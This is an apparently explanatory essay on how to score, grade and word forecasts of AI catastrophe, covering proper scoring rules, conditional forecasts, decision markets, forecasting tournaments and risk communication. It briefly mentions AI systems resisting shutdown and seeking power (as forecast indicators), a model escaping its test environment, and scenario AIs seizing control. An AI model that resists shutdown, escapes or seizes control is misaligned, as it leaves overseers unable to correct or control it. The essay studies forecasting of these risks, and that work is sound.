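Nobody can score an assurance like Andreessen's, because it gives no probability. When a forecaster gives one, scoring it takes only simple arithmetic once the outcome is known. But the condition of an AI forecast may never be met, and then there is nothing to score. Catastrophes are also rare, so decades of outcomes can provide little evidence about whether a stated probability was right.

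### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)².

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Zero is again perfect, and worse forecasts get more negative scores.

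| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Both are strictly proper scoring rules. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, explains that under such rules forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 10 percent and reports it expects a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Reporting either 0 or 20 percent would worsen that to 0.10. Scoring by the plain difference between forecast and outcome isn't proper. The same person would expect 0.18 for reporting 10 percent and 0.10 for reporting zero, so the rule would reward them for reporting no risk.

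The logarithmic score is better than the Brier score for rare events. If a catastrophe happens, the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who said 1 percent from one who said 0.1 percent, although the first thought it ten times as likely. The logarithmic score separates them clearly. It also gives a harsh but defensible infinite penalty to anyone who said zero and was wrong.

Neither scoring rule works for human extinction. Forecasters can receive a score only if extinction doesn't happen, and then the lowest forecast always scores best. Scoring can therefore test forecasts of mass death, or of events that might lead to extinction, but not forecasts of extinction itself.

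### Grading a forecast in parts

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that AI companies will still be racing each other in 2035. The forecaster puts the chance that AI causes mass death by 2045 at 10 percent if they are still racing and 1 percent if they aren't. The overall probability of mass death is then 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 4.6 percent. The table shows the Brier score for each part of the forecast under each possible outcome.

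| Outcome | Chance | Racing (40%) | Mass death if racing (10%) | Mass death if not (1%) | Mass death overall (4.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, mass death | 4% | 0.36 | 0.81 | Void | 0.91 |
| Racing, no mass death | 36% | 0.36 | 0.01 | Void | 0.002 |
| No racing, mass death | 0.6% | 0.16 | Void | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| No racing, no mass death | 59.4% | 0.16 | Void | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

One of the two conditional forecasts will be void whatever happens. It will most likely be the 10 percent forecast, which a newspaper would probably have quoted.

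The overall forecast always gets a score, but it can hide a disagreement. A second forecaster might think racing 80 percent likely and put the danger at 5.5 percent with racing and 1 percent without. That also comes to 4.6 percent, so the two forecasters would always get the same overall score. Scoring their forecasts of the condition distinguishes them by 2035. If the race has stopped by then, the first forecaster scores 0.16 on the condition and the second scores 0.64.

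With the logarithmic score, but not the Brier score, the scores for the condition and the conditional forecast also add up to the score for the combined outcome. If the companies race and no catastrophe follows, the forecaster gets ln 0.4 for the condition and ln 0.9 for the conditional forecast. The sum is ln 0.36, the score for having given that combined outcome a 36 percent chance.

Voiding a conditional forecast when its condition fails makes the forecast less likely to count, but it doesn't tempt forecasters to lie if they can't influence the condition. The incentives change when somebody uses the forecasts to decide whether the condition should hold.

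### Why a conditional probability is not the effect of a policy

The 10 and 1 percent figures don't show that a government could cut the danger by a factor of ten by ending the race. Companies might stop racing mainly in worlds where AI had turned out to be weak, and so not very dangerous anyway.

The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed as a way to choose policies. Traders bet on an outcome under each possible policy, and the market refunds bets on policies that nobody adopts. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices reflect both an action's effects and what the decision to act would reveal. For example, if an American president sent the military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, the order would also suggest that he was willing to take other risks. Traders should therefore raise their estimate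 of the chance of nuclear war by more than the no-fly zone alone would justify.

This effect can make a helpful AI policy look harmful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI is dangerous in one in five possible worlds. A pause in development halves the risk of catastrophe in every world, from 20 to 10 percent in the dangerous ones and from 1 to 0.5 percent in the others. Governments see warning signs, so they pause in 80 percent of the dangerous worlds and only 10 percent of the others.

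| | Pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in worlds where governments choose this | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| Risk if every government did this | 2.4% | 4.8% |

A correct conditional forecast gives the top row, where pausing seems to more than triple the risk. The bottom row gives the effect of the policy. Forecasters can get closer to that effect by using a more specific condition, such as "a pause begins in 2028 and no serious AI incident has happened before then". The forecast then compares a pause with no pause when governments have seen similar evidence.

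Hanson acknowledged in 2013 that prices can mislead when decision makers know things that traders don't. In reply to Dynomight, he said that traders and decision makers should use the same kind of conditional probability, but he took no position on which kind. This doesn't show that the top row measures the effect of a pause.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem either. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays a dollar for heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. Traders should pay more for B, because if others discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and bets on it will be refunded. For the same reason, a policy that might be excellent or disastrous can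 look better than a reliably good one. One commenter objects that the argument fails for bets large enough to trigger the flip, so the market might still pick the best option even if the prices of unlikely options mislead.

Refunds can also reward lying. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a manager will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60 percent chance and B 80 percent. An expert thinks A's chance is really 70 percent and B's price is right, so the expert can profit only by correcting A's price. But if the manager hires B, bets on A are void. The expert therefore does better by pushing B's price below 70 percent so that the manager hires A. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that the false bets on B cost nothing, because that market becomes void.

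Chen and colleagues prove that experts have a reliable incentive to be honest only if the decision maker might take any available action. The market must also scale up the scores for unlikely actions. If a manager hires the worse-looking of two developers one time in twenty, the scores from those hires count twenty times as much. *Replication Markets* (2020) uses the same correction for bets on whether scientific findings will hold up, because researchers repeat only some of the studies. But no government would agree to adopt the worse-looking AI treaty one time in twenty.

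### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of possible catastrophes a 5 percent chance and another gives each 1 percent. Each catastrophe that doesn't happen favours the lower forecast by a factor of 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, while each one that does happen favours the higher forecast by a factor of 5.

To reach odds of 20 to 1, the logarithms of these factors have to add up to ln 20, or about 3.0. If 5 percent is right, each question contributes on average

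0.05 ln 5 + 0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.99) = 0.041,

so it takes about 73 questions. If 1 percent is right, the average contribution is

0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.95) + 0.01 ln(1 / 5) = 0.025,

and it takes about 121.

Luck also affects how many questions it takes to reach 20 to 1. If 1 percent is right, there is a 48 percent chance that the first 73 questions all pass without a catastrophe, which would be just enough. Offsetting a single catastrophe among them would take about 39 more questions that pass without one.

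The questions must be independent, and their conditions must have come true. If conditions hold only 40 percent of the time, forecasters need to start with about 180 to 300 questions. Asking every year whether AI has caused mass death doesn't produce independent questions, because each year's answer depends largely on the same facts about how AI works. Researchers have therefore tried to judge catastrophe forecasters by other means.

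### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most obvious substitute is to score people's forecasts of nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute collected many such forecasts in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-range questions) took part.

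*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the tournament's procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and finally showed everyone the other groups' arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts after each stage, and most spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would be resolved in 2024 and 2030.

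After months of debate, the tournament's experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The tournament defined extinction as world population falling below 5,000. The median expert put the chance at 3 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later happened.

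| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast language models improve at answering questions. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the experts are favoured by only about 3 to 1.

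The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-range questions. Both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off on the price of green hydrogen and on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat that rule.

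Forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, which is the tournament's most important result for judging catastrophe forecasts. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The tournament therefore gives little reason to trust either the 3 percent or the 0.38 percent estimate. A superforecaster can accept that AI has advanced faster than expected and still think it is unlikely to kill everyone.

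The questions due in 2030 will add some evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

### Conditional trees

Answers to questions about test scores may be weak evidence about extinction because nobody chose the questions for that purpose. In *Conditional Trees*, a later study from the same institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the danger.

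Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named plausible earlier events that would change it. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers then chose a small set for longer study.

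They ranked questions by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average. For an indicator C and a disaster D, the share removed is

1 − [P(C) H(P(D | C)) + P(not C) H(P(D | not C))] / H(P(D)),

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) measures the uncertainty in a probability p. A useless question scores zero, and one that settles the matter scores 100 percent. In the earlier example of racing companies and mass death, learning whether the companies kept racing would remove about 12 percent of the uncertainty.

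| Question | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 6.3% |
| Will AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030? | 3.6% |
| Will developers have to disable an AI that seeks power by 2050? | 1.6% |
| Best of the popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.3% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. This is a useful improvement, but popular questions were an easy standard to beat because people choose them for interest rather than for how much the answers would tell us about extinction.

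The question about shutting people out ranked first among those resolving by 2030 for both the superforecasters and a separate group of worried experts. If the event happened, the superforecasters would on average multiply their estimate of the extinction risk by 13, and the experts would nearly double theirs. To be consistent, anyone who would multiply their estimate by 13 can give the event at most a 1 in 13 chance, so the most likely result is that it doesn't happen by 2030.

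How far such a forecaster should then lower the estimate depends on the exact chance they gave the event. Starting from a 0.25 percent risk of extinction, a forecaster who gave the event a 5 percent chance should lower the risk to about 0.09 percent, while one who gave it a 1 percent chance should lower it only to about 0.22 percent. Publishing both figures beforehand would let others check whether the forecaster follows through.

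The rankings come from very few people, so a single strong opinion could push a question to the top. They also show only what forecasters think would change their minds. An event could remove much of a forecaster's uncertainty and still have nothing to do with whether AI kills people. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that once the first answers are known in 2030, researchers could check whether forecasters revise their estimates as they expected to. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public version on a forecasting website, pairs the extinction question with four of the indicators and stays open until July 2100.

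### Repeated panels and reciprocal scoring

In its 2025 review of the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute announced a longitudinal panel that repeatedly questions the same experts about AI progress. Its *About FRI* lists expert panels and conditional forecasts about policy among its main work.

Asking a panel the same questions repeatedly shows who changed their mind, when, and after what evidence, while a one-off tournament records their views only once. It also produces more resolved forecasts per person. But in a panel on AI progress, as in the tournament, accurate forecasts of what AI can do may be weak evidence of who is right about the danger. Anyone scoring the panel's conditional policy forecasts also needs to distinguish what a policy would cause from what its adoption would indicate about the circumstances.

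Reciprocal scoring asks people to predict what other forecasters will say, so organisers can grade the answers as soon as the others have replied instead of waiting years for the outcome. If the other group is skilled and trying to be accurate, the best guess at its forecast should usually be close to the best guess at the truth. The tournament used this method for some questions and also asked participants for their own forecasts, so they could still say where they disagreed with the group.

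On its own, reciprocal scoring rewards agreement. Someone who puts the danger at 20 percent but expects the other group's median to be 3 percent will score best by answering 3 percent, even if 20 percent is right. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that prediction markets that never check a real outcome reward honesty only under a common prior, meaning that everyone would hold the same beliefs given the same information. This assumption looks doubtful for AI risk, because the tournament's participants shared their arguments for months and still differed by a factor of about eight. Reciprocal scoring is more useful for encouraging careful thought than for finding out which side is right.

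### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has graded part of *AI 2027* by measuring how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. If the scenario has a company reach some revenue after 12 months and the company takes 16, the pace is 75 percent. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated an overall pace of about 65 percent.

The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the scenario predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent.

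The overall result depended heavily on how the 15 predictions were combined. Seven of them concerned computing power, so the preferred method averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Without categories, the mean was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent. Using categories is sensible because it keeps seven related predictions from dominating the result, but nobody had fixed the method before the results were in.

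By August, the team put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. That looks like a large improvement, but both of February's direct averages already fell within this range, so some of the change may come from the method. The team also changed the list of metrics:

- **Dropped:** It removed old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. The benchmarks had included one of the worst misses, while most of the computing predictions had been on pace.
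- **Not graded:** It skipped the prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget because it had too little data.
- **Split:** It graded the speedup from publicly available AI separately from the speedup inside companies.
- **Questioned:** Its biggest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI, and it wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure.

Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but not for judging the original forecast. Grading against the same list of predictions on both dates would show how much of the improvement was real. A grade of the whole scenario should include public attention, although it is weak evidence of when the technology will arrive.

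One published graph also contained an error, so the forecast can be graded against either the graph or the team's model. METR measures the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. By February, that length was growing at 66 percent of the pace on the graph, which is the fairer grade for what readers saw. It was growing at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the model, which is the better comparison for testing the model itself.

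A more serious objection concerns "uplift", the speedup that AI gives to AI research. Uplift drives the scenario, yet its pace in February was only about 17 percent. The stated reason was mostly a lower estimate of uplift at the start, which shifted the whole curve down but left its slope similar. But nobody can observe uplift directly. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates to put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. An overall grade that depends on uplift can therefore change a lot within months.

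Outside forecasters have found the story hard to grade too. FutureSearch contributed to the original timelines, and its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) says it can't measure how many details were right. It instead lists striking parallels, such as an AI that became a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Some are loose, such as the comparison between the US government's blacklisting of Anthropic and a passage in which officials sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers". Anyone who chooses parallels afterwards can find some in most detailed stories. Still, FutureSearch's forecasts had been more cautious than the scenario's, and the parallels moved its forecast for superhuman programmers only from 2032 to 2031.

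The team also recorded some misses in its descriptions of events. Its prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects in mid-2026 had not come true, and the team doubted that leading companies had reached the level of security it predicted.

All these grades cover the years before AI takes over AI research. The scenario's AIs do not try to seize control until later, so even a perfect score to date would be weak evidence about that attempt. World3 has the same limitation because it has matched the data only during growth.

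### What would void the 2026 timelines

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made its timelines conditional on AI development going "as fast as is technically feasible". The team thought this was more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. Readers can more easily add their own view of politics to a technical forecast than remove someone else's political guess from a combined figure.

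Taken literally, though, the condition has never held, because companies could always develop AI faster by spending more on chips or skipping safety tests. On that reading, the forecast was void on the day it appeared. The team clearly meant something narrower, since its example is the absence of government intervention to slow AI down. In November it assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The table applies both versions to events that could happen before the forecast date.

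| Event | "As fast as is technically feasible", read literally | "No substantial deliberate slowdown" |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty stops the largest training runs for two years | Void | Void |
| One leading company pauses for two weeks | Void | Probably still counts |
| Investors lose interest and cut funding | Void | Still counts |
| A war cuts off the supply of chips | Void | Still counts, unless the aim was to slow AI |
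| Companies spend heavily but research gets harder | Still counts | Still counts |

The November wording is much better for scoring because it leaves the forecasters responsible for their judgments about investment and the chip supply, which their model tries to predict. Most of the doubtful cases depend on what counts as "substantial". A two-week pause hardly matters to a forecast that spans years, but ten such pauses might.

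Graders also have to treat hits and misses alike. Suppose a government slows AI down and an AI that can replace human researchers still arrives in 2027, as forecast. Graders have to void this forecast, just as they would if the AI had not arrived by then. If they counted such hits but voided the misses, forecasters could improve their expected scores by naming earlier dates than they believed. The arrival would still be good evidence that the forecasters had been right about the technology.

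### Separating inputs from responses

Climate scientists test old models by replacing the assumed emissions with the real ones. AI forecasters could do something similar with computing power, investment and regulation, which would let them score some forecasts that would otherwise be void.

Suppose a forecasting model predicts that an index of AI ability will rise 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the computing power used to train an AI. The forecaster assumes that compute will grow 100-fold, so the model predicts a rise of 20 points. Compute actually grows 30-fold, and the index rises by 14 points. Given the actual growth in compute, the model would have predicted a rise of 10 × log₁₀ 30, or 14.8 points. So about five points of the six-point error come from the assumption about compute, and the model's estimate of how ability responds to compute was nearly right.

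The AI Futures Project's model already has roughly this form. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, and better software adds further points. An outsider could enter the actual compute and check whether the model predicts the right level of ability. But all three inputs are harder to replace with actual values than emissions are.

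| Input | What to record | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Size of the largest training runs, and total compute for research | Companies keep these figures secret. |
| Investment | Spending on chips and data centres | It rises when AI does better than expected. |
| Regulation | Dates and details of limits on training or release | Governments may act because the danger has grown. |

Secrecy is already a problem. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but they were extremely uncertain.

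Investment is partly a result of AI progress. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found that the leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and revenue helps pay for more compute. If AI improves faster than a model predicts, investors will probably spend more, and entering their actual spending into the model would hide part of its error. A fairer test would separately grade the model's predictions of how much ability a given amount of compute produces and how much investment a given level of ability attracts.

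A cap on training compute slows the growth of AI's abilities, while mandatory safety tests might make an AI of a given ability less dangerous. A single rating of regulation, such as "strict", wouldn't distinguish these effects. Governments may also regulate because they have seen something alarming, so a correlation between strict rules and accidents wouldn't show that the rules caused the accidents.

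The step from ability to danger is the hardest to test. Forecasters could start with indicators from the conditional trees. They might give a 3 percent chance that developers will have to disable a power-seeking AI by 2035 if training compute grows tenfold, and 8 percent if it grows 100-fold. But every extra input means more void forecasts. With two levels each for compute, investment and regulation, only one of the eight combinations can come true. A published formula would avoid this, because graders could insert whatever values occurred. The AI Futures Project's online model lets readers insert values to forecast when superintelligence will arrive, but it has no equation for what superintelligence would do to people.

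## How to word an AI catastrophe forecast

Most people will encounter a forecast of AI catastrophe as a single sentence, such as "AI could kill us all by 2030". That sentence has no conditions or probability, and nobody can tell what would count as evidence against it before 2030. The best evidence on how people react when such warnings don't come true is from weather forecasting, with some from climate campaigns.

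### Expired dates and false alarms

Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe for *Apocalypse now?*, and the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. They point out that there are no earlier cases to compare apocalyptic forecasts with, and that people only ever see such forecasts fail. But their count doesn't show whether the expired dates reduced trust in climate scientists.

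LeClerc and Joslyn tested this more directly in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), in which students decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of sixty winter nights. LeClerc's thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20 percent. Each night a computer advised the students, and depending on their group, it recommended salting once the chance of a freeze reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent.

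At the 10 percent setting, 68 percent of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, compared with 53 percent at the 40 percent setting. Average trust was 2.3 on a six-point scale at the first setting and 2.8 at the second. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the researchers called the effect of false alarms significant but moderate. Students didn't follow the 40 percent advice any more closely, perhaps because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

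Some students also saw the probability of a freeze. With the 20 percent setting, this cut the average expected cost from $1,050 a night to $991. Following the advice perfectly would have cost $920. Raising the setting to 30 percent, which produced fewer false alarms, made no significant difference, so telling people the probability helped more than warning them less often. But in an earlier experiment, students who saw a run of bad forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

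Evidence from real disasters is mixed on whether false alarms weaken later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, where on average almost nine in ten of a county's tornado warnings were false. The share of false warnings in people's counties did not predict whether they said they had taken protective action, and most had little idea what that share was.

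Deaths are a better measure than what people remember doing, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways Simmons and Sutter could not control for. Victoria University of Wellington's overview *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't stop people who understand the basis for a warning from responding to it.

These effects probably won't be the same size for AI forecasts. Weather warnings come often, from one source, and people soon see whether each was right. AI forecasts come from many people and may take years to resolve, and acting on them could be far more disruptive than sheltering overnight in a basement. The benefit of stating a probability is more likely to apply to AI, because a forecaster who says 6 percent has already told people that the catastrophe probably won't happen.

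### Deadlines

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that global warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Newspapers reported this as "12 years" to avoid catastrophe, keeping the earliest date but dropping the condition.

In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argue that climate deadlines invite cynicism when the date passes without disaster. Politicians can also extend a deadline without solving the problem, for example by reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth while emissions continue. And a deadline suggests sudden disaster, although most climate damage builds up gradually. The article is a commentary and reports no experiment, and they acknowledge that the deadline may have increased urgency, as the youth climate movement showed. Wagner and Samaras call the deadline "both entirely wrong,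 and oh so right" in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*

A deadline can also discourage people after it passes. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) cites a 2017 *Nature* essay warning that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions did not start falling after 2020. Emissions dipped during the pandemic, then rose again. The warning looks about right for the 1.5 °C goal, but anyone who took 2020 as the last chance to act would have given up in 2021, even though every further cut would still have reduced the damage.

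The cliff-edge objection is weaker for AI, because people who fear losing control of AI think there could be a moment after which nobody can fix the problem. But that moment could come years before anyone dies, so forecasters need to say whether their date refers to that moment or to the deaths. In November 2020, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. Repeating this as "doom by 2030" would have changed its meaning.

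### Words, numbers and hedges

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and say what probability each one expressed. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 percent, but readers' estimates were much closer to 50 percent. A 2014 study found the same tendency across 24 countries. Readers' estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numbers as well as the words.

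This finding should apply fairly directly to AI forecasts because it concerns how people read probability words. "Could" is even vaguer than "likely" because it fits any probability above zero.

Hedging with words also loses some readers. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 2.2 million Twitter posts about research. Among posts by the same person, a post that was one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4 percent fewer reposts. In an experiment with 292 people, uncertain wording lowered willingness to share a post by 0.22 standard deviations and trust in it by 0.39.

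But the experiment compared heavy hedging with exaggeration. In one pair of posts, the first said a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic works, and the second said the study suggests it "might potentially" work. A forecaster can avoid both hedging and exaggeration by giving a number. Earlier research that Stavrova and colleagues review found that expressing uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in hedging words rather than numerical ranges.

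Rode and Fischbeck found that climate forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters did, so Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. The link between uncertainty and online presence is only a correlation, and a celebrity's forecast may spread because of who made it.

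### Tests of AI messages

Recent tests suggest that extinction is a poor opening for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans, who saw sets of four and picked the most and least compelling in each. Jobs ranked first and children also did well, while existential risk ranked last. This method only compares messages with each other, so it can't show how many people the existential risk messages would have persuaded. Several of the researchers work in campaigning and communications.

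A forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, the lowest of the harms tested. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most effective story started with current harms such as lost jobs, moved to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophe.

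People's estimates of extinction risk can also change in a single evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent. Sixty percent of newcomers to the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come, and the survey doesn't show how long the change lasted.

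These results are useful to campaigners, who can choose which harm to talk about, but a forecaster asked about extinction can't answer by talking about job losses. Forecasters would benefit more from tests of whether readers still remember a forecast's condition a month later, and how they react after its date passes.

### Building the forecast

Here is "AI could kill us all by 2030" as a full conditional forecast, made in December 2026. **All the numbers are invented.**

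| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Harm | AI kills at least 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. Half of this risk is human extinction. |
| Condition | Before that happens or the period ends, no government or agreement between companies stops the largest AI training runs for six months or more. |
| Horizon | The deaths occur between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030. |
| Probability of the condition | 70 percent |
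| Probability of the harm | 6 percent if the condition holds and 4 percent if it doesn't, or 5.4 percent overall |
| Early indicator | By the end of 2028, a developer needs more than a week to shut down an AI that resists. If this happens, the 6 percent rises to 18. |
| What would count against it | The indicator does not occur by the end of 2028. The 6 percent then falls to 3. |
| Effect of action | A six-month pause in 2027 would cut the 6 percent to 3. |

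The original sentence covered only extinction, and nobody would be alive to score that forecast if it came true, so the new one adds a lower threshold of a tenth of humanity dying. It still gives extinction separately, because replacing it with the lower threshold would change the claim. The forecaster should also name a panel to judge whether AI caused the deaths, since people could disagree about its role in an engineered disease or a war.

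The condition covers only deliberate pauses. If progress slows because investors lose interest, the forecast still counts. The overall probability is the weighted average of the two branches, 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.054.

If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, that outcome will favour a sceptic who said 0.5 percent over a forecaster who said 6 percent by only about 1.06 to 1. The indicator gives readers something to check two years earlier. Assuming there is no pause, the forecaster gives the indicator a 20 percent chance of being met, and would revise the forecast to 18 percent if it is met and 3 percent if it is not. Weighted by their probabilities, the two revised figures have to average 6 percent, the original forecast (0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 3 = 6). If they averaged 9, the forecaster would already expect to raise the forecast and should raise it now.

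Governments would mostly pause when AI already looked dangerous, so the gap between 6 and 4 percent understates how much a pause would reduce the risk. The last row therefore needs its own estimate. The forecaster in this example expects a pause to halve the risk.

Small percentages are easy to dismiss. In another of LeClerc's experiments, salting was worthwhile once the chance of a freeze reached about 17 percent. When the chance was just above that, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. A forecaster can help by also explaining what the percentage means, which here is that cutting the risk by three percentage points would prevent at least 24 million deaths on average. "A pause would halve the risk" is also true, but LeClerc warns that relative figures can make people overcautious, so it is fairer to give both the absolute and relative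 figures.

### A version short enough to repeat

Few people will repeat the whole table. A short version, with the same invented numbers, could be:

> If nobody pauses AI development, there is a 6 percent chance that AI kills at least 800 million people by the end of 2030.

A headline could say "Without a pause, AI has 6% chance of causing mass death by 2030, forecaster says". The condition comes first because people who shorten a sentence tend to cut the end. The next sentence should give the overall probability of 5.4 percent, which accounts for the chance of a pause, for readers who want to know how worried to be.

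A newspaper may still drop the condition. That would do little harm in this example, because the conditional and overall probabilities are close. When they are far apart, the forecaster should put both in the headline. A title that gives only a year, as *AI 2027* does, makes the date easier to remember than the probability.

### When the forecast changes or the date passes

The forecaster can draft most of the follow-up in advance. If the indicator has not occurred by the end of 2028, the revision might read:

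> January 2029: We gave a 20 percent chance that a developer would need more than a week to shut down an AI that resisted. This did not happen, so we have cut our forecast from 6 percent to 3 percent, as we said we would. The condition and the end date have not changed.

If the period then ends quietly without a pause:

> It is January 2031, and nobody paused AI development for six months, so our forecast counts. We originally gave a 6 percent chance that AI would kill 800 million people, and it did not. This is slight evidence that our figure was too high, but it does not show that the danger has passed.

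If there was a pause:

> January 2031. Governments stopped the largest training runs for eight months in 2029, so our 6 percent forecast is void, and we don't count it as a success. Our overall forecast of 5.4 percent and our 70 percent forecast that there would be no pause still count.

The note should appear on the same page as the original forecast, and the forecaster should send it to the journalists who covered it.

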